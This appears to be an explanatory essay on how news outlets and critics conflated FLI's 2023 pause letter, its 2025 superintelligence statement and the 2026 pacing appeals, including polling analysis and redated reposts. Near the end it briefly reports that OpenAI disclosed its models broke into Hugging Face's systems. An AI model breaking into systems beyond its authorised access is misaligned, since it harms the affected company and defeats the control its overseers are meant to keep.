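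The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) gives two more figures that are easy to misread. In a separate question, 73% supported continuing to develop advanced AI in a "slow, heavily regulated" way. An "immediate pause" until developers prove the technology safe had 64% support. The figures add up to 137%, so at least 37% of respondents must have supported both.

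The 5% is the share who wanted companies to develop superhuman AI "as quickly as possible". Tegmark counted everyone else when he said in the press release that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", and he repeated the figure in his debate with Ball. But the 95% includes about 11% who chose normal business processes, which in 2025 meant several companies competing to develop it first. Another 16% gave ambiguous answers, and about 4% gave answers that fitted none of the categories.

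The poll also contains more direct evidence against Tegmark's figure. Bryson Gillette asked separately whether people supported "unrestricted development" of advanced AI, and 39% of the respondents who knew least about what AI can already do said they did. That group was 15% of the sample, so its supporters alone make up about 6% of all respondents. The poll supports a weaker claim than Tegmark's, that roughly two-thirds of Americans oppose developing superhuman AI under present conditions.

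The figures also suggest that the Statement's two conditions are linked. If scientists reached a consensus and the public believed them, the 34% who want confirmation first might join the 16% already in favour, bringing support to half the country, or about two-thirds counting all of the ambiguous group. FLI did not say whether either share would count as "strong", or whether support from Americans alone would be enough. One in five respondents said they trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety, so a scientific consensus would not persuade everyone.

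People sometimes compare these results with polls from 2023, which asked about a temporary pause instead. On 3 April that year, YouGov (2023) told 20,810 US adults about the pause letter and its signatories' fears, and asked whether they would support "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". Support was 69%, with 13% opposed. A few days later, YouGov tried three versions of the question on a smaller sample. Support was 57% with no mention of the letter, 61% with the original wording and 60% when the question also included the critics' case. *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation* (Rethink Priorities, 2023) reported another poll from that year, in which 51% supported a temporary pause.

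None of YouGov's questions mentioned superintelligence or any condition for resuming development. The difference between 69% in 2023 and 64% in 2025 is not good evidence that support fell, especially since YouGov got 69% and 61% from identical wording about a week apart. Someone could have supported the six-month pause in 2023 and chosen "normal business processes" for superhuman AI in 2025 without changing their mind.

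## How reports and critics blurred the two

Reporters have sometimes described one appeal in words that fit the other, but they have rarely mistaken one for the other outright. Old articles about the pause letter also keep reappearing with new dates.

### Details in the wrong place

No major outlet in English or Spanish seems to have listed Elon Musk as a signatory of the Statement or Geoffrey Hinton as a signatory of the pause letter, which would be the crudest mistakes. People who put Hinton on the 2023 list are therefore probably misremembering. Some report on the Statement may well have mistakenly used "six months" or "GPT-4", which come from the pause letter, but that error would be harder to track down and there is no well-known example.

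The cases closest to confusion are minor. On the day the pause letter became public, Kahn (2023) wrote in Fortune, in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, that the signatories feared AI systems might be "on the path to superintelligence". The letter's main text does not use that word, but it raises the same worry, so Kahn's paraphrase is fair.

Two months later, Causes.com published *AI Experts Issue Warning About 'Extinction' Risk* (2023), an article about the CAIS statement, under the question "Do you think there should be a six-month moratorium on AI development?" A reader skimming the page could easily conclude that Hinton and the other signatories wanted a moratorium, which the CAIS statement did not propose. Goudarzi (2023), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists the day before, described the two texts in separate paragraphs. Her only mistake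 was writing "ChatGPT-4" for GPT-4.

The clearest factual error about Musk is the omission of his signature on the 2023 pause letter. In the September 2026 Axios article *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Berkowitz (2026) wrote that Musk "had pointedly not joined previous industry-wide calls for any kind of slowdown". Berkowitz may have meant calls from inside the industry, such as an employees' letter that July, but "any kind" is hard to reconcile with Musk's signing of the pause letter.

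### Pause, halt, suspend, ban

The most misleading headline was *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025), from the technology news site SiliconANGLE. Hinton and Bengio had called for a prohibition on superintelligence, not AGI, and a prohibition sounds more lasting than a suspension. The reporter defined AGI as AI "capable of performing many tasks better than humans", then quoted the Statement as if "superintelligence" meant the same thing. On that definition, the signatories would have been calling for a ban on products already on sale, because the AI models of 2025 did many tasks better than most people.

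SiliconANGLE's version sounds somewhat like the pause letter, but the reporter probably did not get it from there, because the only earlier appeal in the article is a 2024 letter in which current and former AI company employees asked for more openness about risks. Loose language in the industry is a likelier cause. CBS News' *Many big names in group of unlikely allies seeking ban, for now* noted that some people say "superintelligence" where others say "AGI".

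Fortune nearly swapped the terms for the two appeals. Kahn's 2023 headline referred to a "6-month ban on creating powerful A.I.", while the web address of Nolan's 2025 article contains the words "call for pause". Both reporters also used "moratorium". A web address matters less than a headline, but people see it in shared links. Those who read the articles were unlikely to be misled, since Kahn explained that the halt would last at least six months and Nolan quoted the Statement's conditions.

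Nolan's headline also says the signatories "call on AI labs to halt their pursuit of 'superintelligence'", and her text repeats this. The 2023 letter addressed the labs, but the 2025 statement named nobody, so Nolan's wording could make readers think FLI was again asking companies for voluntary restraint, which they had already refused once. Her reading had some basis, since FLI's context note mentioned "leading AI companies", and CBS News also thought the appeal was "squarely aimed at tech giants". Cryptopolitan's *US group rallies media, tech figures in call to check artificial superintelligence* (2025) went further and said the signatories were "asking governments and AI companies to suspend all superintelligence work".

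Other outlets understated or overstated the duration. The Nation (Thailand)'s *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) described the signatories as "calling for a pause". AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) made the prohibition sound permanent, though the conditions follow in the second sentence. In Italy, Ferri (2025) wrote in L'Indipendente that public figures "chiedono di bandire" (ask to ban) superintelligence, which is defensible since FLI used the same word.

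The word "halt" doesn't distinguish the two appeals. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) used "petition halt development" in the web address of its report on the pause letter, and the same words would have suited the Statement two and a half years later.

### Reports that kept them apart

A reporter can prevent the confusion in one sentence. TIME reported in 2025 that FLI had earlier published "a different open letter" calling for a six-month pause on powerful AI systems. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) described the 2023 request as "a six-month halt on AI training". Both reports simplified the request, but they made clear that there had been two appeals and that the earlier one specified a duration.

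The phrase "Ban, for now" in the CBS News headline may be the best short description of the Statement, because it conveys that the prohibition would start at once and could later end. CBS News also described the 2023 letter separately, named Musk as its most prominent signatory, and reported how Max Tegmark answered when asked whether he had approached Musk again.

### "The AI Pause group"

The technology site The Decoder headlined its article on the 2025 statement *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. FLI did run the earlier pause campaign, and the article makes clear that the new statement called for a conditional ban. But "another" suggests that FLI's previous appeal was also about superintelligence, and "AI Pause group" could also mean PauseAI, a separate campaign organisation.

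The Decoder also changed the meaning of Stuart Russell's remark that the Statement was not a ban in the usual sense. The reporter wrote that "this time the group isn't calling for" such a ban. Russell had not said "this time", and the phrase implies that FLI had called for one in 2023. The article then describes FLI's 2023 request too broadly, as a pause on "advanced AI research".

A label like this encourages readers to carry over their opinion of the first appeal to the second. Someone who thought the pause letter was naive might dismiss the Statement before reading it. Sriram Krishnan's blunter label, a "Stop AI" letter, had the same effect.

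### Old news with new dates

On 29 September 2026, an account called "Real-time Bulletin" on the Chinese portal Sina reposted a 2023 article about the pause letter, *千人联名叫停 AI 研究？* (2023). Founder Park, a Chinese technology publication, first ran the article on 29 March 2023. It asks whether a thousand people's joint call to halt AI research was a good question or more like performance art. The Sina page includes the original date, but the new date appears twice above it.

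The mistake was plausible because more than a thousand AI company employees had signed a letter about the pace of AI two months earlier, and Dario Amodei had called for a slowdown on 12 September. But a careful reader would have noticed that the article describes GPT-5 as still in training, although OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 by July 2026.

Founder Park investigated the false signatures. It entered an invented name on FLI's form, saw the number of signatures fall from 1,125 to 1,123, and quoted Yann LeCun's denial that he had signed. It also noted that Hinton had not yet taken a public position. These details were useful in March 2023, but in an article dated 2026 they could make readers suspect that signatures on the July employees' letter were forged.

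The same thing has happened in English and Spanish. techyes' *Elon Musk and top AI researchers call for pause* copies a 2023 report from The Verge under a page title ending "Breaking News & Latest Updates 2026". The Peruvian broadcaster Latina marks Reuters' *Elon Musk y otros piden una pausa en la inteligencia artificial* as updated on 18 July 2024, while Reuters' dateline reads "29 mar", without a year.

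Even careful publishers can add to the confusion through the dates on their pages. The code of Perrigo's March 2023 report on TIME's site contains a modification date of 13 November 2025, three weeks after FLI launched the Statement. Search engines can read that date, though it is not visible to readers. FLI's site has likewise given its own 2025 press release a date in 2026. Most of these misleading dates probably come from publishing software or sites seeking search traffic, not from an attempt to deceive. A mention of GPT-4 as newly released is the quickest sign that an article is about the pause letter.

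### The slowdown appeals of 2026

Two newer appeals are easy to confuse with FLI's, and with each other. In "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September, Amodei called on AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly.

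| Appeal | Signatures in early reports | Who was to act | Start of any slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | more than 1,100 | AI labs, or governments if the labs did not | at once |
| Superintelligence Statement, October 2025 | from 700 to more than 1,000 | nobody named | at once, but only for superintelligence |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | from 1,134 to 1,376 | the US government | later, if it proves necessary |
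| Amodei's essay, September 2026 | none; it is an essay | AI companies, with government support | at once |

*1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) described the July request correctly: "It is not a call to stop." Peter Wildeford, of the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that he had talked to many of the signatories and that "they don't want a pause". The signatories did not all agree about what should come later. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* (Mowshowitz) reported that one OpenAI signatory thought the world might soon need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban, while another was "not in favor of stopping".

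Dean Ball, who had argued against the Statement, signed the July letter as OpenAI's head of strategic futures. He did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but thought it would be negligent to have no plan for one. Leo Gao signed both the Statement and the July letter. Neither was being inconsistent, because the Statement is about not building superintelligence yet, while the July letter is about having the means to slow down.

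An opinion piece in Deseret News (2026) said the employees wanted to slow AI development "until humans ensure that these models can be controlled". The employees had not asked for that condition, which is close to the first of the Statement's two. The columnist then grouped the letter with earlier "similar calls" and said none of them had made any difference. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described momentum for "an AI pause or pacing mechanism", as if the two were interchangeable.

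The employees had avoided the word "pause", choosing "pace" instead and asking only for preparation. Mowshowitz thought this let people sign even if they believed a slowdown was premature. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, he quoted the AI safety researcher Daniel Eth, who compared pausing to stepping on a car's brakes and pacing to not attaching a giant rocket engine to the car, at least until somebody can switch the engine off.

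Amodei's September essay is closer to the pause letter, because he wanted companies to act straight away. But he did not ask them to stop training, and he did not set a threshold like GPT-4 or a period like six months. He also thought democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries, chiefly China. Murphy (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, called his proposal a "global slowdown", which leaves out that limit.

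Musk responded that "Dario is right", and Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis supported the general direction but thought the details needed work. Musk backed a slowdown in both 2023 and 2026, but that does not show where he stood on the Statement, which he did not sign. Altman's agreement does not mean that he had come to support either of FLI's appeals.

Several of the main reports on the 2026 calls did not mention FLI's appeals. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown, in call echoed by rivals*, compiled from AFP and Reuters, traced Amodei's essay back to Anthropic's position in June and the employees' letter in July. It described the June position as a call "to slow or suspend development", whereas Axios had described a call for a "pause" mechanism. This is the same confusion between preparing for a slowdown and starting one. Senator Bernie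 Sanders, meanwhile, was pushing for something that does resemble both FLI appeals. Berkowitz summarised it as forcing a pause and making the most advanced AI illegal.

### Why it happens, and what it costs

The obvious causes of the confusion are that FLI organised both appeals, that people such as Yoshua Bengio and Steve Wozniak signed both, and that short headlines usually leave out the threshold and the conditions. The early signature counts were also similar, so "More than 1,000 people sign AI letter" would have been a reasonable headline in March 2023, October 2025 and July 2026.

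Musk's fame probably adds to the confusion. Ferri linked to a Wired Italia article whose web address includes "lettera Elon Musk" ("Elon Musk letter") as a name for the pause letter. People who remember that letter by his name may expect to find him among the signatories of the 2025 statement.

FLI's motives in 2023 and 2025 were similar, which also makes some of the confusion understandable. Writers have some grounds for treating the two appeals as one campaign, but they go wrong when they infer what the signatories requested from that shared motive.

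Confusing "suspension" with "prohibition" misleads readers little if the conditions are quoted nearby. Substituting AGI for superintelligence is more misleading, because it changes which systems a signatory wants stopped and could make someone who happily uses today's AI look like a hypocrite. Describing the Statement as addressed to the labs makes it seem to depend on their goodwill. A critic can then cite their failure to pause in 2023 as proof that the Statement is futile, without considering whether governments could enforce a prohibition.

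The mix-up can also mislead supporters. Those who think the Statement calls for only a pause may sign it without noticing that the prohibition has no end date.

### Did the pause letter hurt the cause?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed the Statement but not the pause letter, thinks the letter did lasting damage. In 2023 he considered it deeply flawed but was glad it existed. In his post about the Statement, he wrote that he had been wrong, arguing that the letter had weakened the CAIS statement and had for years been "used as a club with which to browbeat or mock" people who warn about advanced AI. Their opponents claim they must have wanted a pause in 2023 or must want one now, which he says is usually untrue.

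He is an example himself, since he believes that superintelligence could kill everyone, yet wrote in July 2026 that until recently he would have opposed forcing labs to slow down because it would have been premature. He reconsidered because OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In 2023, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis also warned of extinction but did not sign the pause letter.

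Some early evidence suggests that the letter became a convenient target. In July 2023, BCS, the UK's chartered institute for IT, circulated an open letter against predictions of AI doom. Fortune (2023) reported that BCS contrasted its own letter with "a letter, signed by Elon Musk" that called for a pause BCS considered "unrealistic" and helpful to "bad actors". But BCS did not claim there that everyone worried about AI wanted a pause. This example supports Mowshowitz's point about the target better than his point about the mockery, for which he gave no examples in that post.

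A critic could answer that the charge is true of many people. The letter's signatories did ask for a pause in 2023, and FLI has never disowned the letter, so it is fair to ask whether they still think the pause was a good idea. The critic could add that anyone who says a technology may kill everybody should expect to be asked why they would not stop it. Mowshowitz answers that the danger lies in superintelligence and not in the next ordinary model, but this position takes longer to explain than a call for a pause.

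His later post also weakens his case against the letter. The employees' "Pacing the Frontier" avoided the word "pause" and did not ask anyone to slow down, yet he reported that many opponents immediately ignored those distinctions. If opponents ignore even careful wording, they would probably have found something else to attack without the pause letter. The letter may even have helped the CAIS statement by making it look moderate, though there is no way to test either possibility.

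His complaint about fairness does not depend on whether the letter did more harm than good. Believing that AI is dangerous is not evidence that someone wanted to stop at GPT-4. Anyone making that accusation can check FLI's public list first.
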